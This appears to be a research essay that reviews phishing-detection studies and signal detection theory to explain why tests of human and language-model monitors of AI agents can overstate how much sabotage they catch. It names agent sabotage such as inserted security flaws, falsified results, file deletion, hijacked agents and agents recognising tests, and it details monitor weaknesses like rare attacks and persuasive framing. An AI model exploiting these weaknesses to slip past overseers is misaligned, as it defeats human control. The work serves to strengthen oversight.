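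The set-up explains most of the apparent conflict. In *Better Beware*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) showed all 152 participants, recruited online, a cartoon about how to detect phishing. The participants then went through 19 phishing and 19 genuine emails. For each one, they answered "Is this a phishing e-mail?" and rated how bad the consequences would be if it was phishing and they fell for it. Even the participants who didn't know the base rate were therefore thinking about phishing throughout. Parsons and colleagues compared people who were looking for phishing with people who weren't, while both of the groups that Canfield et al. compared were looking for it. Once people are already looking for phishing, an extra fact about the test may make little difference.

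Both results also fit older research on lying, which Canfield and colleagues cite. That research suggests that people detect deception better when they know some has occurred, because they can interpret the clues better.

Still, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of knowing the base rate. If it had two groups of 76, and hit rates varied between people as much as Canfield and colleagues report, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points. It could easily have missed a difference of 4 or 5 points. Telling people a base rate is also different from making them work through hundreds of harmless emails for every harmful one.

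These participants did poorly even though they were on the lookout for phishing. They correctly identified 56% of the phishing emails and 77% of the genuine ones, which gives a d' of about 0.9. Across this experiment and a second one with the same emails, the share of participants who recognized a given phishing email ranged from 15% to 85%. Even when participants were 90% to 99% confident about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. A poor score in an experiment can therefore still overstate everyday performance.

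In *Gone phishin'* (2016), a news release about the study, Canfield explains that some people caught the vast majority of phishing emails only because they tended to think everything was phishing. The release also reports that participants didn't click about three quarters of the phishing links, though they identified only just over half of the emails as phishing. People can avoid a link without being sure it is dangerous, just as a reviewer can delay an agent's work on a vague suspicion.

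Extra caution can still be worthwhile. Canfield and Fischhoff, in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, estimated that making people less inclined to trust emails brings a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. The balance could be different for AI agents, because someone has to investigate when a reviewer wrongly stops an agent, while wrongly ignoring an email may do little harm.

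### Reminders without lessons

If merely thinking about phishing improves performance, a simulated phishing email may have some of the same effect as training. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a study led by researchers at ETH Zurich, tried to separate the effect of thinking about phishing from that of training at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. Between August and October 2021, the company sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to each of 4,554 randomly chosen employees. The employees knew the company ran such tests, but not that this study was under way.

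The researchers randomly assigned the employees to nine groups. In one group, entering a password took people straight to a training page. In another, people who entered a password got no training, but the next morning they received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. A third group got both, and people in the control group were never told they had failed. The table covers only employees who entered a password at least once.

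| Response to a failure | Employees | Entered a password twice | Entered a password all three times | Clicked all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% | 5.6% |

The warning email did significantly better than the training page on clicks, but the difference in passwords was not statistically significant. Adding training to the warning brought no clear benefit. However, these percentages represent small numbers of people. The 7.9% in the control group is ten people, compared with one in the training group and two in the warning group.

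Interviews with 25 employees support the same conclusion. Of those who remembered the training page, almost none had gone through its contents, and the few who did said they already knew the advice. Most interviewees instead valued the regular reminder to stay alert. They had volunteered from among about 200 people the company invited, so they may have been unusually interested or polite.

Lain and colleagues never tested a plain reminder. Their warning email also carried a threat and involved the employee's manager, either of which could have made people more careful. An email sent before the first simulation came closer. It promised three of the nine groups a box of chocolates for correctly reporting phishing. Lain and colleagues compared one of these groups with the control group and found no significant improvement in detection. But the other treatments began only after an employee failed,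 so all three groups promised chocolates can be compared with the other six on the share of employees who entered a password at least once. That share was 23.3% in those three groups and 26.9% in the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred trials. The researchers did not plan this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that an announcement can make people slightly more careful for several weeks.

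### A test that creates the alertness it measures

A phishing simulation program can therefore change employees' behavior while measuring it. Suppose employees click on 20% of phishing emails when they haven't thought about phishing for months, and on 12% in the month after a reminder. A company that tests every two weeks will measure 12% from the second test onward. That figure is accurate for real attacks too, but only while the tests continue. If the company stops testing and keeps quoting the last score, it will eventually understate its click rate by 8 percentage points.

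The interval between tests also affects the result. Lain and colleagues left at least two weeks between emails because earlier research had found that the effects of such exercises last about 10 to 30 days. They suggest that trials that found no benefit from training may have spaced their emails too far apart to detect a temporary rise in alertness. A company could check this by leaving a random group of employees untested for six months, then sending all employees the same email. The difference in click rates between the two groups would show how much of the usual score depends on recent testing.

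Knowing about a testing program can also make people less careful. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, reports the criticism that employees may click on a suspected simulation out of curiosity or to boycott the program, and may not report it because they assume the IT department already knows. Some of the Swiss interviews support this. One employee was certain that two of the emails were bad and opened them anyway. Another, who had failed two of the three tests, was confident that every phishing email they had received at work was a test. Such an employee may treat a real attack as another test.

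### What a reviewer of AI transcripts knows

Awareness of testing covers at least three kinds of knowledge, which affect a score differently.

| What the overseer knows | Who knew it in these studies | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests exist | Employees of the Swiss company | Little distortion if real and planted cases look alike |
| A test is under way | Parsons and colleagues' informed group; all of Canfield et al.'s participants | Usually too high |
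| What to look for | The same two groups | Too high for the kind of harm named, perhaps too low for others |

Knowing that tests exist can change how people work, but if they can't tell planted cases from real ones, it changes their response to both in the same way. A reviewer who reads every transcript more carefully because some are planted will also catch more real sabotage. The score becomes misleading only if planted cases stand out, for example because the testers' sabotage has a recognizable style.

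Knowing that a test is under way makes participants take extra care that doesn't carry over to ordinary work. This usually raises the hit rate. It can also lower the threshold for flagging, because a false alarm in an experiment doesn't interrupt a colleague's project. However, a missed attack in an experiment does no damage, which gives participants some reason to flag less. Canfield et al. found that people who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. On balance, people whose only task is to find attacks will probably find more of them than people who are also doing other work.

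Telling reviewers what to look for helps them catch the kind of harm the testers describe. If reviewers are told that an agent may have inserted a security flaw, they will read the code for flaws and may pay less attention to a falsified result in the agent's report. None of these phishing studies measured that loss of attention, because each tested for only one kind of harm. Telling reviewers what to look for doesn't distort the score if they get the same instructions at work.

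A person who reviews AI transcripts in an experiment usually has all three kinds of knowledge. The researchers have recruited them for the purpose, told them that some transcripts contain sabotage, and often described what it might look like. Their hit rate is therefore probably higher than the same people would achieve on the same transcripts during routine work. An engineer who approves an agent's actions between meetings may know that the company sometimes plants attacks, but rarely has a reason to suspect the action on the screen. (The agent may also recognize that it is in a test, which is a separate problem.)

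Automated monitors are easier to test fairly in this respect, because developers can give a language model monitor the same written instructions in the test and in deployment. That advantage is lost if the test prompt describes the planted sabotage more specifically than the deployment prompt does.

For human reviewers, the best remedy is to place harmful transcripts in their normal queue without telling them when. This involves some deception. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz note in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* that the demands of ethics and accuracy conflict, because protecting participants can make an experiment feel different from a real attack. The Swiss study used a workable compromise in which employees knew about testing in general, and the researchers explained the study afterward and let anyone withdraw their data, which 14 people did.

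A developer could measure the effect of awareness by giving the same planted transcripts to two groups of reviewers, one that knows it is being tested and one that is doing its ordinary work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 80% to 60%, each group would need to judge about 80 planted transcripts, or more if some reviewers are much better than others. The informed group could do this easily, but the other group would have to review about 8,000 transcripts to keep planted ones down to one in a hundred.

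## Experiments that made attacks rare

Few tests of human overseers keep planted transcripts down to one in a hundred, which is expensive to do. In the experiments by Parsons and colleagues and by Canfield and colleagues, half of the emails were phishing. Harm is much rarer in real inboxes and logs of agent activity. This rarity necessarily lowers precision, for people and programs alike. It can also lower people's hit rate, because people who almost never find anything tend to miss more of what is there.

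### Three attacks in 300 emails

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) measured this effect in a simulated clerical job that used emails containing sensitive personal information. Participants worked through 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 emails) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and as attacks became rarer, accuracy declined with the logarithm of the attack rate.

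On a logarithmic curve, every halving of the attack rate lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points. Going from 20% to 10% would lower accuracy as much as going from 2% to 1%, although in a set of 300 emails the first step removes 30 attacks and the second removes three. The curve's shape is less certain than its direction, because many curves that steepen toward zero would fit results from only three attack rates. A logarithmic curve also can't be right at very low rates, where it would predict negative accuracy. Accuracy is also hardest to measure at the 1% rate, because someone who sees three attacks can only catch 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them.

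Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": a better email filter makes attacks rarer, and people then miss a larger share of the attacks that remain. Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails, 200 of them attacks, and its staff miss 10% of the attacks, so 20 succeed. A filter that blocks 96% of attacks leaves eight among 808 emails, or about 1%. If staff still missed 10%, an average of 0.8 attacks would succeed. If rarity tripled their miss rate to 30%, the average would be 2.4. The filter would still cut successful attacks by 88%, but not by 96%. A company that tested the filter and the staff separately, then multiplied the two miss rates, would expect only a third of the successful attacks it actually gets.

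Like these email users, an engineer who approves the actions that a monitor has let through rarely sees an attack, because the monitor has already removed the obvious ones. A reviewer who reads only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged sees attacks more often, but they may still be rare. METR's monitor setting, for example, could produce about 500 false alarms for every real case.

### Why people miss rare targets

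Psychologists first described the effect in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. The paper also lists replications with letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

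Making targets rarer mostly changes searchers' criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that people searching for rarer targets have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that no target is present. If they were only getting worse at telling threats from harmless objects, their false alarms would not fall too. The effect reverses when targets are common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) cites an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target and searchers raised more false alarms than usual.

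Two other causes contribute, and a tester would need to treat them differently. People look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to the same review of screening research. A reviewer who stops reading a transcript on page three cannot find sabotage on page ten, however suspicious they are, so early stopping also reduces sensitivity. Other misses are slips: people get used to answering "nothing here" and press the button too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that such misses largely disappeared when people could correct their answers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this kind of explanation only in some circumstances, but reviewers of AI transcripts should have an undo button anyway because it is so easy to add.

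Training and experience don't remove the effect. The clearest evidence from professionals comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert readers missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice and 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common, according to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. This is close to the comparison that developers of AI oversight need, since the cancers were identical and only the setting changed. But readers in that session probably also knew they were in a study, which may explain some of the 18-point gap.

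Wolfe and colleagues also studied newly trained airport security officers. Hopkin recounts in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the officers searched five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The officers did better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Unlike with the mammogram readers, the same people did the same task throughout, so awareness is a less likely explanation for the difference.

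### How far a shift in criterion can move the hit rate

The two formulas for d' and c from signal detection theory can be turned around to give the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(0.84) is about 80%. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 1.68 reads 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful.

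| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful transcripts missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 20 | about 1,980 | about 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 5% | 48 | about 500 | about 550 |
| 2.7 | 3% | 0.02% | 97 | 2 | 99 |

Moving the criterion from 0 to 0.8 more than doubles the misses, even though the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless transcripts as well as before. A shift of that size is realistic. If sensitivity stayed constant in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a shift of about 0.95. The difference between the two groups of mammogram readings corresponds to a shift of about 0.65.

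The table also shows why people might drift in this direction without being careless. The reviewer at 0.8 makes about a quarter as many errors as the reviewer at 0. Somebody who wanted only to minimize the number of errors would set the criterion at about 2.7 and catch almost nothing. Whether a given criterion is sensible depends on what each kind of error costs:

best c = ln[(1 − b) / (b × k)] / d'

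Here b is the base rate and k is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a criterion of 0.8 is best if a miss is about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best criterion is close to 0. For reviewers at work, false alarms waste time and annoy colleagues every day, while most misses never come to light, so their criterion will probably drift higher than the company would want.

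A test in which half the transcripts are harmful can therefore overstate a human overseer's hit rate. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful transcripts in the test might catch 52% in real use, where attacks are rare. A classifier with a fixed threshold would catch 80% in both settings, and the test would mainly overstate its precision.

Because most of the shift is in the criterion, testers can partly correct for it by combining the d' from the test with the false-alarm rate at work. When harm is rare, nearly everything reviewers flag is harmless, so the share of all transcripts they flag is a good estimate of their false-alarm rate. If they flag 5% at work, a d' of 1.68 implies a hit rate of about 51%. Testers can calculate this without planting anything in the working queue.

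This correction fails when reviewers know they are being tested, because that seems to raise their sensitivity too. The corrected figure is also too high if reviewers stop reading early in their real work, because their d' is then lower than in the test. A developer who recruits reviewers for an experiment, tells them to look for sabotage and makes half the transcripts harmful should treat the corrected figure as an upper estimate.

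### Practice with frequent phishing

If rare attacks make people reluctant to flag, training with frequent attacks might make them more willing to flag, or it might teach them what an attack looks like. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) separated these two possibilities in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*. They first tested participants on emails of which 20% were phishing, then trained separate groups on emails of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. The final test had a mix similar to the first.

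The frequency of phishing in training changed how readily participants called an email phishing in the final test, while detailed feedback on their decisions improved their sensitivity compared with learning only whether they had been right.

In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) then added an experiment in which participants lost a point for each wrong answer. They recruited 302 new participants and compared the 297 who passed at least one of two attention checks with 296 people from the earlier work, who had faced no penalty. Each person trained on 40 emails, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. Across both experiments, the frequency of phishing emails in training had a strong effect on the change in criterion (p < 0.001) and no detectable effect on the change in sensitivity (p = 0.284). Participants became slightly more reluctant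 to flag emails after training with 25% phishing, but flagged more readily after training with 50% or 75%. The penalty made no significant difference to either measure.

The experiments found no effect on sensitivity, but individual results varied enough that they could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 in d' between training groups. For the reviewer in the example above, with the criterion at 0, an extra 0.3 would raise the hit rate from 80% to 84%. Any effect on sensitivity was probably much smaller than the effect on the criterion. Participants also grew more overconfident after training with 50% or 75% phishing and less so after training with 25%, so training with frequent phishing may make people more confident without making them better judges.

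Research on visual search has found similar results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection, which was to insert short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary trials. The bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

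More false alarms may be acceptable. If a missed act of sabotage is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, moving a reviewer's criterion from 0.8 back to 0 is an improvement, and planting frequent harmful transcripts is one way to do it. But the company should plan for the extra reviewing. In the example, catching 28 more harmful transcripts out of 100 brings about 1,500 extra false alarms. For a company that can't handle that many, detailed feedback after each decision seems better, since raising d' can increase hits without increasing false alarms.

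It isn't clear how long a change in criterion lasts. The 2024 phishing experiment took about half an hour on average, and the airport officers' improvement lasted at least into the next set of images. Neither experiment shows that reviewers would still be more suspicious the following week. Lain and colleagues took a figure of 10 to 30 days from earlier research on phishing exercises. That is a reasonable first guess, but it describes how long people stay alert after an exercise, not how long they keep a criterion formed by seeing many attacks.

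Practice with one kind of attack may also do little to help reviewers catch others. In a luggage-screening game analyzed in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection of each type of banned item fell with the logarithm of how often that type appeared. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognize. But if people adjust to the frequency of each type separately, a reviewer who regularly sees planted transcripts of agents deleting files may remain just as likely to miss a falsified experiment.

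### Monitors that read one item or many

A conventional classifier scores each transcript separately, so making attacks rarer does not change its hit rate or false-alarm rate, as long as the kinds of attacks and harmless transcripts stay the same.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that detect agents following an attacker's planted instructions. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector raised about twelve false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only how many of the harmless runs looked suspicious moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share.

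A language model that reads one transcript per prompt resembles a fixed classifier as long as its instructions stay the same. But developers may tell it how common sabotage is, which can move its criterion. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked small open-weight models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, telling them in some prompts that 20% of the texts were AI-generated and in others that 80% were. The criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d' changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. For a monitor with a d' of 1.68, a shift of 1.19 centered on the neutral point would change the hit rate from 60% to 92% and the false-alarm rate from 8% to 40%.

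Laubrock also compared the models with an ideal observer, which would adjust its judgment of every text by a fixed amount when the stated share changed. Before the training that turns a base model into an assistant, all six models adjusted too little. Afterward, five of the six adjusted too much, by up to 3.9 times the ideal amount. But most of the models performed close to chance on this task, and a stated base rate should have less influence on a monitor that has strong evidence. Developers can avoid the problem in a test by using the deployment prompt word for word, including any statement about how common attacks are.

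Monitors can also pick up the base rate from the prompt when they judge several items at once, which developers sometimes have them do to save money. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested this most directly in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave three small language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. In lists of the same length, the models found a larger share of the harmful sentences as those sentences rose from 5% to 50% of the text. At 50%, the models also became worse at recognizing harmless sentences. A shifting criterion would produce this pattern, which resembles what happens to people.

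In a second experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and the models' hit rate fell. The drop could be due to rarity, length or both, since a longer list gives the model more to keep track of. The models still estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly accurately, even when they picked the wrong ones.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed in *Judged in Company* that neighboring items can influence a verdict, though they did not vary the share of harmful items. They gave five open-weight models social-media comments to rate for harm, first one at a time and then in batches of 25. One model flagged 49% of the comments one at a time and 31% in batches, though it ranked them by harmfulness about equally well both ways. Another flagged 48% either way. Xie and Alanwar also lowered a model's earlier ratings within a batch by one level,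 which changed between 8% and 54% of its later decisions, depending on the model and task. A run of harmless items, and the low ratings they receive, could therefore affect how a monitor judges a harmful item that follows.

These were all small models, and stronger ones may be steadier. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied how another AI's work was presented to five language-model overseers, without changing the work itself. As the account of the AI's checks became more detailed, the share of correct answers that the most susceptible overseer wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two Claude models from Anthropic barely changed. All five overseers caught nearly every planted error, but the evidence of each error was always in view. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) likewise found that language models kept most of their safety verdicts when given new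 or distracting context, and changed them more often where they had less prior knowledge. Any effect of rarity may therefore be small for obvious sabotage and larger for ambiguous sabotage.

Harmful actions can be rare even when a monitor reads one transcript at a time, because a long transcript contains many actions. If an agent takes 500 steps and one is harmful, the base rate within the prompt is 0.2%. A staged test that uses short transcripts, or fills them with sabotage, could then overstate a language-model monitor's hit rate, just as an even mix of harmful and harmless cases does for people. Developers can easily check this by placing the same harmful action among 10, 100 and 1,000 harmless steps. To separate the effect of rarity from that of length, they can keep the transcript at 1,000 steps and vary how many of the other steps are harmful.

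## Phishing test scores compared with later behavior

Test design, participants' awareness and the rarity of attacks can each make an overseer's test score differ from their performance at work. To find out how much the score still predicts, researchers have to compare it with behavior outside the test. A few phishing researchers have done this. Their results bear on whether a test predicts which attacks are most likely to get through, which overseers are most likely to miss them, and what share of real attacks an overseer will catch. A test can predict one of these well and the others badly.

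### Which emails get through

In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) tested whether the emails that fool people in a laboratory also fool people outside it. They asked 97 undergraduates to rate 160 emails each, half of them phishing, on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The pool of emails included 84 simulated phishing emails from an earlier field experiment. In that experiment, researchers sent one email a day for 21 days to each of 158 other people, who did not expect phishing, and a browser plug-in recorded whether they clicked.

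Emails that the students rated as less suspicious had tended to draw more clicks in the field. Across the 84 emails, the correlation between suspicion and clicks was −0.22 (p = 0.048), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to almost zero. The ratings therefore account for about 5% of the variation in how the emails ranked by clicks. Hakim and colleagues also compared the 44 emails that got at least one click with the 40 that got none, and the students had found the clicked emails less suspicious (p = 0.04). That comparison uses the same ratings and clicks, so it adds little evidence. Hakim and colleagues call the effect small and say it needs replication.

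The correlation may be weak partly because each email went to only about 40 people. An email that fools 2% of people would get no clicks from 40 recipients about 45% of the time, and one that fools 5% would get none about 13% of the time. Some of the 40 emails that nobody clicked were therefore probably more effective than others, even though their measured click rates were all zero. Noise like this pulls a correlation toward zero. The correlation with the true click rates would be about −0.31 if chance produced half of the variation in the measured rates, and about −0.44 if it produced three quarters. The suspicion ratings should be less noisy, since an average of 46 students rated each of these emails on a finer scale than click or no click.

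Even a larger field experiment would probably not produce a very strong correlation. An email's difficulty depends on who receives it, as NIST's Phish Scale recognizes, and the students, who were 19 on average, differed from the people in the field experiment. They were also looking for suspicious emails rather than getting through their own mail. Still, the result fits the workplace evidence that testers can partly predict which attacks will succeed. At the firm Rozema and Davis studied, employees' click rate was about twice as high for emails rated hard as for those rated easy.

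Hakim and colleagues' experiment cannot show which people fall for phishing, because one group rated the emails and a different group clicked on them. The students who rated the emails most accurately might still click on phishing emails at home.

The field experiment was also a staged test. Researchers wrote the emails, modeling them on authentic spam, and the recipients had agreed to install the plug-in, which they believed was tracking their internet use. The correlation is therefore between a test that people knew about and one that they didn't, and neither test was compared with responses to real attacks.

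The students did rate some genuine phishing emails from public collections, and on average found them about as suspicious as the simulated ones. Students who were more suspicious of the simulated emails were also more suspicious of the genuine ones (r = 0.45). That correlation could come from the students' criterion alone, since a student who suspects every email will give both kinds high ratings.

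The simulated harmless emails were less realistic. The researchers made them by editing phishing emails to remove bad grammar and an aggressive tone, and the students found them more suspicious than real harmless emails. A test that used only the edited emails would overstate how many false alarms people raise on ordinary mail. Developers who make harmless transcripts by editing the sabotage out of harmful ones could have the same problem. They can check for it by also giving the monitor ordinary transcripts.

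### Who falls for them

In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) had 182 people aged 18 to 90 rate 40 emails, half of them phishing. Over 30 days, the same people also received 60 simulated phishing emails in their personal inboxes, without knowing that the emails were part of the study. Those who were better at telling phishing from safe emails in the rating task were less susceptible to the simulated phishing emails. The correlation was −0.21 (p = 0.006), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.35 to −0.07.

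This is better evidence that a test can rank people, but the ranking is a poor guide to individuals. If both scores follow normal curves, a correlation of this size means that in a random pair of people, the one with the better test score would also do better at home about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If an employer picked the 10% of staff with the worst test scores, about 18% of them would be among the worst 10% at home. That is nearly twice the rate expected by chance, but more than four fifths of those picked would not be in that group.

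The home measure was coarse, which may have weakened the correlation. Participants got one point for ever opening a simulated email, one for ever clicking a link and one for ever submitting information. Someone who clicked once got the same point for clicking as someone who clicked 40 times, and opening an email, which is usually harmless, counted as much as giving away a password. The wide range of ages may have strengthened the correlation, because older participants did worse on both tasks. The test might therefore predict less well among colleagues of similar age.

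### What one click predicts about the next

Employers usually judge who is most likely to fall for the next phishing attack by who clicked on earlier simulations, rather than by a laboratory test. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records from 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large US research university. The campaigns ran between 2016 and 2020 and covered more than 19,000 faculty and staff.

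Of the employees who clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked. Reporting was far more consistent. Of those who reported one email, 42.6% also reported the next, compared with 4.1% of those who had not.

These figures imply a correlation between one email and the next of about 0.12 for clicks and 0.37 for reports. A standard formula, the Spearman-Brown formula, estimates how reliable a score becomes when testers combine several emails:

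reliability = (k × r) / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of emails and r is the correlation between any two of them. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 30 emails for clicks and about 7 for reports. At one email a month, a company would need about two and a half years to get a dependable click score for each employee and about seven months to get a dependable report score. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the emails are interchangeable and that people don't change. A repeatable report score may also mostly reflect whether an employee knows where the reporting button is. Even so, failing a single simulation is a poor basis for deciding who needs help.

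The difference between 20.0% and 9.3% has two possible explanations. Some employees may always be more likely to click, perhaps because they get more email or know less about computers. Or clicking once may have made employees more likely to click again. At this university, people who clicked landed on a friendly training page and suffered no consequences, which could have taught them that clicking is safe.

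Lasting differences between people could produce a gap of this size by themselves. Suppose a tenth of employees click on 40% of simulated phishing emails, the rest click on 8%, and no click affects the next. The chance of a click would then be 19% after an email that was clicked and 10% after one that wasn't, because frequent clickers make up a larger share of the people who have just clicked.

Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically. They made several estimates of how much clicking on one email raises the chance of clicking on the next, adjusting for different factors in each.

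| What the estimate adjusts for | Effect of a click on the next |
|---|---|
| Neither past behavior nor lasting differences | 11.6 points |
| Past behavior | 9.8 points |
| Past behavior and recorded signs of lasting differences | 7.1 points |
| Lasting differences, including unrecorded ones | 1.4 points |

To adjust for past behavior, Hydari and colleagues estimated each employee's chance of clicking from earlier clicks and reports, then gave more weight to employees who did something unlikely given their history. This weighting makes those who clicked and those who didn't more alike in their earlier behavior. To adjust for lasting differences between employees, they used recorded information such as department, job status and whether the employee clicked on the first email they received. The 7.1-point estimate relies on this information alone, so it includes the effect of any lasting susceptibility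 that the records miss. The 1.4-point estimate also adjusts for each employee's unrecorded tendency to click. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as plausible lower and upper bounds on the effect of the last click.

They also conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees, which they estimate may account for 85% to 90% of it. That estimate depends on the lower bound. If the true effect were 7.1 points, lasting differences would account for only about 39% of the unadjusted 11.6 points. The data therefore show that lasting differences matter, but not whether they explain most of the repetition.

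An employer can predict who will click next without knowing why some employees click repeatedly, but the cause affects what the employer should do about them. If the clicks reflect lasting differences between employees, the frequent clickers may need stronger email filters or a different way of working. If people learn to click because their earlier failures did no harm, the employer should change what happens after a failure. An AI monitor that keeps no memory between transcripts can't learn from its last miss, so its repeated misses must come from lasting weaknesses or from the transcripts themselves.

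### Similar attacks, better predictions

A click predicted the next one better when the two emails used similar tricks. Hydari and colleagues coded each email for five persuasion cues: authority, urgency, a financial appeal, curiosity, and references to the university's internal affairs. They then measured how far two emails overlapped:

similarity = cues in both emails / cues in either email

If one email uses authority and urgency and another uses urgency and curiosity, they share one cue out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. A click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next by about 4.1 percentage points when the two had no cues in common, and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical.

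One explanation is that people have particular weaknesses. An employee who clicks on an email about a refund may be easily tempted by money but suspicious of urgent warnings, so the click better predicts their response to another financial offer than to a warning. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a familiar combination of cues can also trigger the same quick, habitual response. Their 4.1- and 11.1-point figures come from the same model as the 7.1-point estimate, so both probably include some lasting differences between people.

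This result is less firm than the number of employees makes it look, because the university sent only 17 different emails. An employee who received all of them contributed 16 consecutive pairs. If a few of the similar pairs were also unusual in some other way, that could produce much of the pattern.

Even so, the result gives developers a reason to check how widely a monitor's score applies. They could test several monitors on agents that delete files, leak data and falsify results, then see whether the monitors that miss the most deletions also miss the most falsified results. If they don't, developers shouldn't use file-deletion scores to choose a monitor for research agents.

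### Malicious files on home computers

All of these comparisons measure responses to simulated attacks. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, looked for signs of actual harm. They gave the phishing detection task from their earlier online experiment to 98 members of the Security Behavior Observatory, a Carnegie Mellon project whose members let researchers monitor their home computers. The monitoring software recorded browsing, installed programs, network connections and other activity.

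The members detected phishing about as well as the earlier online participants. Their scores correlated with their answers to a questionnaire about security habits, but were unrelated to whether their computers had malicious software or files, or had connected to malicious web addresses.

The similar averages show that the task gives consistent results for groups, but not that it would give the same person the same score twice. The best available evidence for individuals is how consistently participants performed across the emails within the task. Over both experiments, that consistency was 0.77 for the phishing emails and 0.59 for all the emails, where 1 is perfect. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with another measure can be no higher than the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.59 still allows a correlation of up to 0.77 with later outcomes. An unreliable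 test is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for finding no relationship.

The small sample is a more likely reason. The researchers had data on malicious files for 93 people, so even a measured correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.20. If the true correlation were 0.21, the size Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found, a study this small would detect it only about half the time. Canfield and colleagues' result therefore makes a strong relationship unlikely, but they could easily have missed a weak one.

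The researchers found at least one malicious file on 84 of the 93 computers, leaving only nine clean ones for comparison. People often defend tests that fail this kind of check by saying that security failures are rare and have many causes. Failures were common here, but an outcome that nearly everyone shares is as hard to predict as a rare one. With groups of 84 and 9, the researchers could have reliably detected only a very large difference in average test scores, of about one standard deviation.

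The other half of the defense, that the outcomes had causes besides phishing, is stronger. The researchers counted a file as malicious if more than one antivirus scanner flagged it, however it had reached the computer. A person could also connect to a malicious address by opening a legitimate page that carried a bad advertisement. People who had installed more software were more likely to have malicious files, and installing software has little to do with recognizing a fake email. A phishing test could therefore predict who falls for phishing and still be almost useless for predicting who has malicious files.

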